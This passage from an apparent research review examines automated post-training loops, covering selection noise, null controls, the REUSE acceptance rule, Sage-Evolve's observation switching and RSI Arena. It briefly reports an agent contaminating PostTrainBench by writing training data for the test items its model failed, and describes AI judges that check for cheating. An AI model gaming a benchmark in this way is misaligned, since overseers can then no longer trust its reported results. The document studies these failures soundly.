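| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Large development gains barely moved the leaderboard score |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the puzzle types helped |

In the early rounds, the agents looked for the weakest type of puzzle, added data or cleaner worked reasoning for it, and kept whatever raised the development score. The weakest type was equations, where accuracy had long been stuck at about 0.65. In round 3, some candidates raised it to as much as 0.82, and the overall development score reached a record 0.93 to 0.94. But their leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

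In a follow-up trial, a worker gave equation puzzles less weight in training. The development score on equations fell, but the leaderboard score didn't, which suggested that equations weren't limiting the model's performance. The meta agent stopped asking for higher development scores and asked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. These included rebalancing overrepresented puzzle types and choosing checkpoints by a reweighted score. In round 4, the development score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

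A difference in the mix of puzzles between the development and leaderboard sets could explain the gap. If equations made up 40% of the development set but only 5% of the leaderboard set, raising accuracy on them from 0.65 to 0.82 would add 6.8 points to the development score and 0.9 to the leaderboard score. Alternatively, the new training data may have resembled the development puzzles more closely than the leaderboard ones. The trials don't distinguish between these explanations.

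Shi and colleagues regard the reversal as a discovery because the system changed what counted as evidence instead of only searching harder. The decision was useful, since a loop that used only the development score would have kept raising that score. But people had already made the leaderboard authoritative and told the agents to compare its scores with the development scores every round. The agents themselves found where the two diverged, tested the apparent cause and changed the search accordingly. The meta agent could give the development score less weight, but unlike a system called Sage-Evolve, it didn't redesign the test behind that score.

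The evidence that the new policy worked is also weak, since it is only a one-point rise in a single campaign. On a test of 1,000 puzzles, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Testing two models on the same puzzles makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a one-point difference could still easily be due to chance.

### How independent is the leaderboard score?

The loop fetched the leaderboard every round and used it to decide which changes to pursue, so the leaderboard influenced development even though Shi and colleagues call 0.86 a held-out score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng classify the evaluation as only partly separate from selection. They also found no audited reruns, no null control and no comparison of earlier and later improvers. An AI assistant helped assign these classifications, and no person individually checked the ones for this study, but they match the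 procedure that Shi and colleagues describe.

The human competitors could use the public leaderboard in the same way. The top score is the best of about 4,000, so it probably reflects some luck too. The comparison between 0.86 and 0.87 may therefore be fairer than either score on its own. Kaggle, the platform that hosts the challenge, usually bases final rankings on test cases that the public leaderboard doesn't use. Those cases would be a better check on both scores.

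The puzzles have definite answers, so the shared judge bias that can mislead self-rewarding models is less of a concern here. The main risk is that the loop selects changes that scored well by chance on the leaderboard's particular puzzles.

### Apparent gains from useless changes

The null loop of Chen, Zhu and Zheng shows how large this effect can be. In this loop, every proposal is useless and the scores differ only because of random errors.

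The first proposal beats the starting system half the time. For the loop to accept the second, it must have the highest of three scores, which happens a third of the time. The 99th must have the highest of 100 scores. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

- 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The loop keeps the system with the highest of 100 random scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this score averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the starting system's. On a test with 500 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, one standard deviation is about 1.8 points, so the loop would appear to gain 4.5 points. An independent test would show no gain on average.

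In A-Evolve-Training, eight workers over four rounds produced at least 32 candidates. If the loop had compared 32 useless candidates, it would still have accepted about three and appeared to gain 2.1 standard deviations of the noise. With a standard deviation of one point, that would be about two of the six points it gained on the leaderboard. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, although luck could explain any one-point step.

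The true effect might be smaller because candidates tested on the same leaderboard puzzles share some errors. If all errors were identical, the loop would accept no useless changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also note that studies of Kaggle competitions and ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

Even so, other systems for automated research have shown similar problems. In Athanor, which also automates post-training, researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, as one would expect if luck had helped select them. In the RSIBench-Data benchmark, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a lower one.

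### Fresh tests, null controls and stricter acceptance

The simplest remedy is to test the result on fresh tasks. These tasks must also not be used to choose checkpoints or training settings, because picking the best of ten checkpoints on a test also favors lucky scores. This removes the selection effect from the reported result, but the loop may still have wasted rounds on useless changes.

A null control runs the same loop with shuffled feedback or changes that can't help, to estimate how much of the gain comes from selection alone. For A-Evolve-Training, all eight workers could train the unchanged setup with different random seeds, and the loop could keep the highest score in each round. This would take about as much compute as the original campaign. Using the one unchanged worker per round instead would take less compute but give only a rough estimate. With four such runs, the true standard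 deviation of the scores could plausibly be from about half to nearly four times the measured one.

Acceptance rules can also allow for noise directly, for example by requiring a candidate to win repeatedly or by a minimum margin. The meta agent did this when it set a threshold based on the variation between runs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found such rules in only 17 of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and null controls are equally rare.

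*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule called REUSE, which lets a loop use the same test set in every round. At its standard setting, there is at least a 95% chance that every change it accepts is a real improvement.

Ordinary corrections for choosing the luckiest of several candidates and for making many comparisons don't account for later candidates that depend on earlier results from the same test. A loop that receives its scores may gradually adapt to the particular test questions. REUSE therefore returns to the loop only which candidate it accepted, if any.

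REUSE can accept one of the eight first-round candidates or none, so it has nine possible decisions. Each decision can lead to a different set of eight candidates in round 2, so that round has at most 72 possible comparisons. Without needing to know what all these candidates would be, REUSE makes its test strict enough to allow for all 72 comparisons, even though only eight take place.

For each comparison, it looks at the tasks on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these on average. Suppose they disagree on 100 tasks and the candidate wins 60. A candidate that is no better has at most a 2.8% chance of winning that many. REUSE requires a much smaller probability, based on an error budget for each comparison:

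- δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (m + 1)(m + 2) · C(t − 1, m) · Kᵐ⁺¹]

Here α is the total chance of error, usually 5%, t is the round, m is the number of changes accepted so far, and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, m) is the number of ways those m acceptances could be spread across the earlier rounds. In the main version, half of δ is used for the acceptance test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

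The formula implies that a candidate needs this many wins out of 100 disagreements:

| | Ordinary 5% test | REUSE, one candidate per round | REUSE, eight candidates per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59 | 63 | 67 |
| Round 4, after three accepted changes | 59 | 70 | 78 |

A loop can use the more lenient middle column if it first chooses its best candidate on separate development data and submits only that one.

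Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classification task about types of forest cover. For 200 rounds, a small language model proposed changes to a prediction program, and each rule decided which to accept using the same 2,000 examples. The researchers repeated this 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to find out which accepted changes had really helped:

| Acceptance rule | Final gain in points | Accepted changes per run | False improvements in all 30 runs |
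|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Use a separate 5% test each time | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Divide 5% equally among all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Accepting the highest score produced a final system as good as REUSE did. Almost a fifth of the accepted changes were false improvements, but they evidently did little lasting damage here. REUSE mainly helped people trust each accepted change, which matters more when a mistake does serious harm or affects how the loop makes later changes.

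Dividing the 5% equally also prevented false improvements, but it was too strict to accept many real ones. REUSE is more lenient in early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. This probably explains much of its advantage. With 10,000 test examples, the simpler method gained 6.90 points, compared with 7.19 for REUSE, so the choice of rule matters less with a larger test.

Sun and colleagues leave post-training for future work, and REUSE would be hard to apply there. Suppose each round has eight candidates, two models have different results on 10% of puzzles, and the loop has accepted a change in each of the first three rounds. Sun and colleagues' formula then implies that REUSE would need about 36,000 puzzles to reliably detect a one-point gain in round 4. That might be feasible if a program can generate the puzzles.

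The bigger difficulty is that A-Evolve-Training keeps recipes and discards models. A test on many puzzles can show that one trained model is better than another, but the better model's recipe might produce a worse model with a different random seed. Testing the recipe itself requires repeated training runs, which the loop doesn't have the resources for.

Hiding the leaderboard scores from the agents would be less of a problem. They could still see every development score, and if REUSE kept rejecting candidates with record development scores, the meta agent could infer that those scores were no longer useful.

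### Did the improver change?

Shi and colleagues argue that a system must eventually be able to post-train a frontier-class model by itself to deserve the term "recursive self-improvement", and they count this run as one example. Their requirement concerns autonomy, which is not the same as improver gain. They also applied the system to Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

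The trained Nemotron model never became a worker or the meta agent, so its improvement couldn't help with the next round. The search policy is a better candidate for an improver that itself changed. It specified which changes the workers should try and how to judge them, and the meta agent rewrote it using the results of earlier rounds. By Luo and colleagues' criterion, this is recursive, since part of what produces the changes depends on the history of past changes. The recursive part is also larger than in CARE, where past cases affect only the screening of conversations.

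Much of the policy was a record of results, including the dead ends and the best settings so far. A conventional search program also keeps such a record and uses it to choose the next settings, but its search method stays the same. The policy also contained methods, such as rules for how large a gain had to be before it counted and when to distrust a development score. The meta agent revised these too, and they could be useful for a different problem.

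It is harder to tell whether the revised policy was better. Every round gave the same starting setup to the same number of workers, so the rising leaderboard scores come close to a comparison of earlier and later policies. But the later policies also included the best settings from previous rounds. Workers that copied those settings would score higher, even if the policy had become no better at finding new ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng disqualify a comparison in another system, SwarmRSI, for a similar reason, because its inherited research notes carried parts of old solutions into new tasks.

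A fairer swap test would use the first and last policies to post-train a different model for a different kind of task. Researchers would first remove the settings and failed approaches specific to the puzzles, leaving the general advice on what to try and which results to trust. If workers with the later policy produced a better model on the same budget, the campaign would have improved the system's ability to post-train models as well as the recipe for the puzzles.

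## Sage-Evolve: changing what the loop measures

Unlike A-Evolve-Training, Sage-Evolve can change the tests that guide its search. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that keeps one benchmark as its goal and looks for new evidence about the model whenever progress towards it stalls.

### How agents get stuck

Much of the evidence that agents stall comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gives each agent a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on a single H100 processor. The agent has internet access but no starter code or training data, and it can use any method. It must not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation script or submit a different model. An AI judge looks for violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score.

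Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, a page that tracks the results, describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence. The agent does need that breadth, but each model it trains only has to do well on one benchmark.

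In March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few examples in the prompt, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Many agents stopped well before their ten hours were up. Nearly all relied on ordinary (supervised) fine-tuning, then wrote up to ten versions of the same training script with different data or settings.

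In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to see how often agents change strategy. They defined a strategy by its training algorithm, its source of data and its sequence of training stages, and counted learning rates, data formatting and bug fixes as execution. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments, only 74, or 2.1%, differed in strategy.

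The first choice also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started by fine-tuning all the model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex CLI usually trained a small set of added weights. The 2.1% is probably an underestimate, because Lim and colleagues could compare data sources in only 1,401 of the pairs. If the other pairs changed their data source equally often, the figure would still be very low, at nearly 4%.

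More information helped but didn't solve the problem. Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an experiment journal, a library of training advice, and a second agent that diagnosed its models and suggested changes. On three benchmarks, this closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and its official post-trained version, compared with 48.6% without the extra help. But in three runs they examined closely, the agent adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 evaluations. The main agent wrote the reinforcement learning code but never ran it.

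Lim and colleagues then restarted three finished runs from a point partway through. In one version they told the agent to reconsider its strategy, and in another they told it which strategy to switch to:

| After the restart | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, no instruction | 47.8% | 52.0% |
| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% |
| Told to switch to a named strategy | 65.2% | 62.8% |

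The agent that was told to reconsider still used supervised fine-tuning every time. On the third benchmark, AIME 2025, no version solved more than two of the 30 problems, which is too few for a comparison.

These restarts show that better strategies were available, but Lim and colleagues chose the restart points and the alternatives after seeing how the original runs ended. Switching strategies doesn't always help. In one PostTrainBench run, changing the algorithm lowered an external measure of writing quality from 0.539 to 0.478. Still, the agents could carry out a different strategy when told to, so Lim and colleagues conclude that the agents don't decide on their own to reconsider a strategy once they have committed to it.

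### Separating the target from the evidence

Sage-Evolve instead attributes the problem to the evidence the agent receives. In many loops, one benchmark score is both the goal and the only guide to the next change. A score of 55% shows how well the model does but not why it fails on the other 45%. Once the agent has fixed the obvious problems, it has little evidence about what to change next and tries small variations.

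Sage-Evolve therefore separates the two roles. The target, which its developers call the anchor, stays fixed. The observation is whatever evidence the agent currently studies, and the loop can change it by choosing which benchmarks to run, which difficulty levels to include, and how finely to break down the results.

The learner is a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, and the improver is an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.8. One round has seven stages:

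1. **Observe.** The loop collects the latest model's results under the current observation.
2. **Analyse.** The agent identifies a weakness, such as questions about very long documents.
3. **Plan.** It proposes a small change to the training data and a result that would prove the idea wrong.
4. **Produce.** It generates new examples or downloads a public dataset.
5. **Validate.** Automatic checks reject data that is poor, of unclear origin, or too similar to test questions.
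6. **Train.** Fine-tuning starts again from the base model, with the original data, all additions kept so far, and the new examples.
7. **Evaluate.** The loop scores the new model on both the target and the current observation.

The loop keeps the new data if either score improves and the target score falls by no more than 0.5 points. This means it can keep data that improves the diagnostic score before the target score. A memory of failed attempts stops the agent from proposing the same change again.

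### Detecting a plateau

A round takes about 12 hours on 64 processors, so the loop needs to notice quickly when its evidence is no longer useful. After each round, it calculates how much the score under the current observation rose for the amount of data added:

- rₜ = (scoreₜ − scoreₜ₋₁) / dₜ
- Rₜ = 0.3 · rₜ + 0.7 · Rₜ₋₁

Here d is the number of added examples in units of 10,000, r is the return on them, and R is a running average that gives recent rounds more weight. The loop declares a plateau when R stays below 0.1 for three rounds in a row. For example:

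| Round | Examples added | Score | r | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 54.0 | | 0.200 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 54.1 | 0.10 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 54.2 | 0.05 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 54.2 | 0 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 54.3 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 54.3 | 0 | 0.067 |

The loop flags a plateau after round 5, despite the small gain in round 4. The observation then changes, and the running average resets because scores from different tests aren't comparable.

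The threshold is low compared with the noise. On LongBench v2, a set of 503 questions about long documents, the average of four evaluations has a standard error of about 0.24 points. If each round adds 10,000 examples, this noise alone gives R a random error of about 0.08, so the loop will declare some plateaus too early or too late. R is also undefined for a round that adds no data, such as one that only changes the learning rate. A false alarm does little harm, because the loop's first response is a closer analysis of existing results.

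### Finer diagnosis, harder items and related tasks

At a plateau, the controller tries three kinds of change in a fixed order. It starts with finer diagnosis because this needs no new tests. In one LongBench v2 run that used only the overall score, seven rounds of adjusting the data mix and training settings raised the score from 53.4 to 55.0, where it stalled. Breaking down the results by document length revealed the problem:

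| Document length in tokens | Share of test | Share of training data | Score at plateau | After adding long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | 35% | 85% | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | 40% | 12% | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Over 128,000 | 25% | 3% | 36.8 | 39.4 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 55.0 | 55.7 |

The diagnosis makes sense, but the improvement is small. A quarter of the test is about 126 questions, so a 2.6-point rise means roughly three more correct answers.

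Two other long-document benchmarks, MRCR v2 and AA-LCR, give better evidence. Progress on them had stalled, and many answers ran past the length limit before reaching a conclusion. The overall score couldn't show whether the model lacked the ability or just failed to finish. The controller therefore had the loop separately measure how many answers were too long (31%) and how many began with a section of written reasoning (91%).

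The model was evidently trying to reason, so the agent checked the format of the training data. The original 450,000 examples included written reasoning, but the agent's additions did not. This mixture had apparently taught the model to start reasoning but not to stop reliably. The agent regenerated its additions with reasoning, and the share of overlong answers fell to 8%. MRCR v2 rose from 87.2 to 90.3, and AA-LCR from 66 to 69.

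*Sage-Evolve-Preview* describes this as a change in format rather than content, but the added reasoning is also new content for the model to learn from. Part of the gain comes from fixing a problem the loop itself had caused, which is useful but different from discovering a new way to improve the model.

If finer diagnosis reveals nothing new, the controller adds harder items. It picks the hardest difficulty level at which a separate reference model solves between 20% and 60% of the items. If the reference model solved 80%, 45% and 10% at three levels, the controller would choose the level with 45%.

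In MRCR v2, the model must find the right passage among two, four or eight near-duplicates in a long conversation. Adding 10,000 examples aimed at the eight-passage version raised scores on the two-passage version by up to 2.1 points but hardly improved the eight-passage score. Data aimed at easier versions did little for harder ones and sometimes lowered their scores. A test can therefore be a useful source of training ideas even after scores on it have stopped rising.

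The last option is to add a related benchmark with a different kind of task. For LongBench v2, the controller added AA-LCR, which requires combining information from several documents, and then MRCR v2. Earlier tests stay in the observation, so the agent gets more evidence each time. The run ends when the controller has no options left or the computing budget runs out.

### Results with matched data

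Sage-Evolve's developers ran the loop separately for eight benchmarks, four on reading long texts and four on following instructions. They compared it with a loop that saw only the overall target score. Both had the same agent, starting data and limit on rounds. The table gives the best model from each run and the training data that the loop had added to it, in billions of tokens:

| Target | Fixed observation | Sage-Evolve | Gain | Added data, fixed | Added data, Sage-Evolve |
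|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| MRCR v2 | 87.2 | 95.6 | 8.4 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| AA-LCR | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| SummHay | 38.7 | 50.1 | 11.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| AdvancedIF | 63.1 | 68.9 | 5.7 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| IFBench | 60.5 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| LIFBench | 89.8 | 93.6 | 3.9 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| LongGenBench | 71.3 | 84.2 | 12.9 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
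| Mean | 66.4 | 73.7 | 7.2 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The two loops used similar amounts of data overall. The amounts differ by up to about a fifth on individual benchmarks, but Sage-Evolve used less data on four of the eight and still scored higher. These figures don't include discarded data or the resources used to run extra tests. The loops also had the same limit on rounds but may not have run the same number.

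On four of the benchmarks, the developers also tested the controller with only one kind of change allowed at a time. The mean was 75.8 with a fixed observation, 77.4 with finer diagnosis, 79.6 with harder items, 78.1 with related tasks, and 82.9 with all three changes. Each change helped on its own, and the combined gain of 7.1 points was close to the 7.7-point sum of the separate gains.

This ablation also helps with a weakness in the main comparison, where the baseline loop uses only one overall score. Most loops use more evidence than that. CARE examined individual conversations, and A-Evolve-Training broke down its scores by puzzle type. The version with only finer diagnosis is closer to those systems, and the full method still beat it by 5.5 points.

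The developers illustrate the effect of harder items with average scores that rise from 87.2 to 95.6, which is the entire gain on MRCR v2. But in the ablation, harder items alone reached only 92.6, so they can't account for the whole rise in the illustration.

The experiments also don't show that the observation has to adapt. Because Sage-Evolve never drops earlier tests, its advantage could come just from having more evidence by the end. The right comparison would be a loop that had the detailed diagnosis, harder items and related tasks from the start. If that loop did equally well, the plateau rule would mainly reduce the amount of evaluation needed.

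Lim and colleagues found that agents tend not to change strategy, and Sage-Evolve does not overcome this either. Every run uses full supervised fine-tuning, even when progress plateaus. In effect, Sage-Evolve gets better results from one strategy by forcing the agent to look at new evidence. Lim and colleagues similarly recommend requiring the agent to choose explicitly, after every evaluation, whether to continue with its strategy or switch.

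### Do the gains extend beyond the target?

All eight gains come from models scored on the benchmark that their loop was meant to improve. Repeated evaluations of these models varied by less than a point, so picking the luckiest score can't explain gains of 3 to 13 points.

More likely, the models partly learned the peculiarities of each benchmark. The agent studies groups of failed test items and creates training data to address them. Rank and colleagues count a very similar practice as contamination in PostTrainBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training data for those exact patterns. Sage-Evolve removes examples that closely resemble test questions, but this filter won't catch data that teaches a benchmark's usual format or most common type of problem.

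The other scores from the LIFBench run show how specific the gains can be. All three benchmarks in this table test instruction following:

| Model | LIFBench (target) | IFBench | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data only | 82.4 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| At the plateau, before adding related tasks | 89.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| After adding both related benchmarks | 93.6 | 59.9 | 61.4 |

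Optimising for LIFBench alone made the model about six points worse on the two related tasks, a loss that the LIFBench score didn't reflect. Adding those tasks to the observation recovered the loss but produced almost no improvement over the original data.

The results for reading long documents are more encouraging. While one loop used only LongBench v2 for feedback, its model's score on MRCR v2 rose from 29.6 to 79.6, so the model had learned something that applied to a different test.

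*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of transfer directly. Agents chose training data for mathematics, programming, science, medicine and finance at the same time. They saw results on one set of questions, but the final scores came from questions they never saw. Claude Code with Opus 5 raised the average by 2.3 points and Codex raised it by 0.6, while a third agent lowered it by 0.3. In seven of nine combinations of agent and base model, visible scores peaked before the last round. These experiments used smaller models and lighter training than Sage-Evolve, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a gain on unseen questions could be much smaller than one on the target.

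*Sage-Evolve-Preview* also compares its mean score of 73.7 across eight benchmarks with 65.2 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model of the same size that Qwen post-trained itself. But the Qwen score comes from one general-purpose model, while Sage-Evolve trained a separate specialist for each benchmark.

### Editing the harness

Sage-Evolve changes what the agent sees and, less often, how the agent responds. To decide how the agent should respond differently, Sage-Evolve searches its memory for recurring mistakes, such as blaming the wrong weakness, skipping a check or repeating a failed experiment. It then proposes several edits to the harness, each changing only one prompt, skill, tool, memory rule or controller rule. Edits can't change the target, its evaluator or the contamination checks, so they can't raise the score by making the test easier.

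Before accepting an edit, the loop replays decisions from its log. It gives the agent the same information as before and checks whether the new decision meets the original requirements. One set of decisions contains the mistake that the edit should fix, and another consists mostly of decisions that went well. If Q is the share of decisions that meet the requirements, an edit must satisfy both conditions:

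- Q(new harness, mistakes) − Q(old harness, mistakes) ≥ 0.1
- Q(new harness, successes) − Q(old harness, successes) ≥ −0.02

Suppose the old harness now gets 4 of 20 past mistakes and 98 of 100 past successes right. A new harness must get at least 6 of the mistakes and 96 of the successes right. If several edits qualify, the loop keeps the one with the highest score.

Replaying decisions avoids a 12-hour training run for every proposed edit, but it is a limited test. The loop designs each edit to fix certain mistakes and then tests it on those same mistakes, so an edit that passes may not work in new situations. A decision can also meet every requirement and still lead to a worse model. Since each edit may lose two percentage points on past successes, several in a row could do noticeable harm.

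The accepted edits change later rounds because the agent uses the new prompts and rules to choose its next changes. This is mechanistic recursion in the sense of Han and colleagues, and it changes more of the loop than in A-Evolve-Training, where only the search policy changed. But Claude Opus 4.8 remains the improver throughout, and the learners, the Qwen models, never help diagnose failures or edit the harness, even as they improve.

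### The transfer to PostTrainBench

To find out whether the edited harness works elsewhere, Sage-Evolve's developers froze it and used it on PostTrainBench. They ran it with two agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, and compared it with the default harness:

| Agent | Default harness | Sage-Evolve's harness | Gain | Gain with official weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 30.3 | 37.2 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
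| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |

The developers used a plain average of the seven benchmarks, whereas Rank and colleagues give more weight to the benchmarks where official post-training adds the fewest points. Weighting the benchmarks this way reduces the gains by more than a quarter, mainly because function calling accounts for half of the rise in the plain average.

Function-calling scores also vary greatly between runs. Rank and colleagues found a standard deviation of 17.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Sage-Evolve's error margins leave out this variation because they cover repeated tests of finished models, not repeated runs of the agent. Still, all seven scores improved with both agents, so a real gain is likely.

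This result is better evidence than the eight original gains, because the harness had developed on other tasks and with a much larger learner. It shows that Sage-Evolve's harness is a better improver than the default, and that its advantage doesn't depend on a single agent. It doesn't show that the edits improved the harness, because the developers compared the final version with PostTrainBench's default and never ran their own initial version there. That initial version already had seven stages, a memory and a plateau rule, all designed by people, and any of these could account for the gain. A swap test would need to compare the initial and final versions of the same harness.

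Other harnesses have raised PostTrainBench scores without adapting their observations. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several, including AutoTrainess, which gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. Switching between two ordinary harnesses can also change the score by more than Sage-Evolve's gain. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in one and 7.7% in another.

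A harness that learns from experience doesn't always do better, either. *EvoMaster* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested one that carries lessons from one study to the next. With the same underlying model, it beat Codex on nine of ten benchmarks but lost on PostTrainBench, where it scored 13.8% and Codex scored 15.9%.

Sage-Evolve's initial and final harnesses are compared directly only on the share of rounds that failed. That share fell from 41.5% to 21.4% with GLM-5.2 and from 35.7% to 15.2% with Claude Opus 4.8. Misdiagnosis and data contamination fell by more than half, whereas runaway text generation, which a harness can do little about, hardly changed. This suggests that the edits fixed some of the mistakes they targeted. The developers say that they "snapped" these percentages to the nearest possible count out of 224 rounds, which is odd because the percentages should have been calculated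 from counts. Fewer failed rounds should leave more time for useful experiments, but the developers didn't report whether the final harness also produced better models.

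## RSI Arena: ten agents retrain models on user votes

Sage-Evolve trained a separate model for each benchmark. In an experiment from October 2026, agents instead had to build one general assistant without knowing which benchmarks would be used to test it. People then compared the assistants, and each agent received the votes on its own assistant and three more days to improve it. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a step towards recursive self-improvement with human feedback.

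### Six days, then three more

The agents were ten frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each post-trained its own copy of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B Base, which has 30 billion weights. This base model could continue text but had never learned the marker that ends an answer, so every agent had to teach its copy to stop.

The first stage lasted six days. Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and $300 for calls to the frontier model that powered it. All ten shared 64 processors and often had to queue for them. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and submitted checkpoints, and each agent's last accepted submission became its final model. Two agents, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Step 5 Preview, joined about two days late but still received the full budget.

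Huang and colleagues told the agents to maximise the quality and capabilities of the final model. They promised a bonus for better results and a score of zero for cheating, such as training on test questions. They didn't name a benchmark, so that the agents would have less reason to game one, and they didn't mention safety.

In the second stage, each agent continued from its own model for three days, with 500 GPU-hours and $150. It kept its earlier notes, code and data, and received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its model. Each comparison included the user's question, both answers and the vote, but not the other model's name. This resembles a data flywheel, except that the agent itself had to work out how to interpret the evidence and train on it.

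### Benchmark progress and adjusted ratings

Huang and colleagues tested every final model on 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and four for safety. Their reference was NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA itself had made from the same base model. They measured how much of the gap between the two each agent had closed:

- progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base score)

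On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, the base model scored 15.0, NVIDIA Instruct 33.3, and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 27.7. The trained model gained 12.7 of the 18.3 points between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, so its progress was 69%. A model's overall progress is its median progress over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points.

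Measured progress depends heavily on the choice of reference. Huang and colleagues switched off NVIDIA Instruct's reasoning mode because that setting was closest to how the agents' models answer. With reasoning on, NVIDIA Instruct scores 74.7 on IFBench, and the Astra-trained model's progress against that score would be only 21%.

For the human evaluation, people at COLM, a conference on language models, and online visitors asked their own questions. Each person saw two answers side by side, without the models' names, and voted for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Huang and colleagues used these votes to calculate ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes.

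In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The main rating therefore adjusts for length and for the number of headers, list items and bold passages:

- log-odds that people prefer A to B = ln 10 · (R_A − R_B) / 400 + Σ γₖ · zₖ

R is a model's adjusted rating, zₖ measures how much more of style feature k A's answer has than B's, and γₖ is how strongly that feature influences voters. For length, z before rescaling is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so 300 tokens against 100 gives 0.5. The calculation estimates γ and R together. If people prefer A's answers only as often as their extra length predicts, A's adjusted rating will be no higher than B's.

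This adjustment removes some of the reward for padding, but it also discounts answers that are longer because they are more complete.

### A working assistant from every agent

All ten agents produced a working assistant. The Astra-trained model made the most progress, with a median of 76%, while the others ranged from 32% to 57%. The Astra-trained model's results varied widely by subject. It outscored NVIDIA Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but closed only 14% of the gap on problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest.

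Its adjusted rating was 1,095, against 1,094 for NVIDIA Instruct. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA Instruct led 1,182 to 1,161. NVIDIA Instruct joined the comparisons only on the third of four days, and its adjusted rating has a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200. The votes therefore show only that neither model was clearly better, not that the two were equally good.

The agents used similar training methods. All ten began with supervised fine-tuning on public instruction data, and six then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Four also generated some data with models and checked it automatically. The agents spent much of their time dealing with memory errors, full storage and queues. GLM-5.3 spent about seven hours on an existing training program before writing its own, which ran about seven times faster.

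Agents that used more GPU-hours didn't tend to produce better models. Across the ten agents, GPU-hours had a correlation of −0.21 with the adjusted rating and −0.01 with benchmark progress. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, yet people rated its model above those of two agents that had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. According to Astra's notes, the jobs that produced its final model took only 8.7 of the 761 GPU-hours it used. The rest went to tests and to alternatives it didn't submit as its final model.

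The agents also differed in skill, so this doesn't mean that compute was useless. Measuring what compute adds would require giving the same agent different budgets. Gemini may have stopped too early. Its model had answered 59 of the 60 questions on a test that Gemini put together, but closed only 41% of the gap on the independent benchmarks.

Agents that choose their own data could cheat by training on test questions. Huang and colleagues searched 37 million training records for benchmark questions and found no training on a test set, although some questions had entered through public data. GPT-6 Astra and MiMo-V2.6-Pro had found and removed such overlaps without being told to.

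### Higher ratings, almost unchanged benchmarks

The second-stage models met in a new arena with new votes. NVIDIA Instruct was the only model in both arenas, so Huang and colleagues compared each model's distance from it before and after:

| Agent | Adjusted rating minus NVIDIA Instruct's | Rating change | Benchmark change | Median answer, tokens | Use of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
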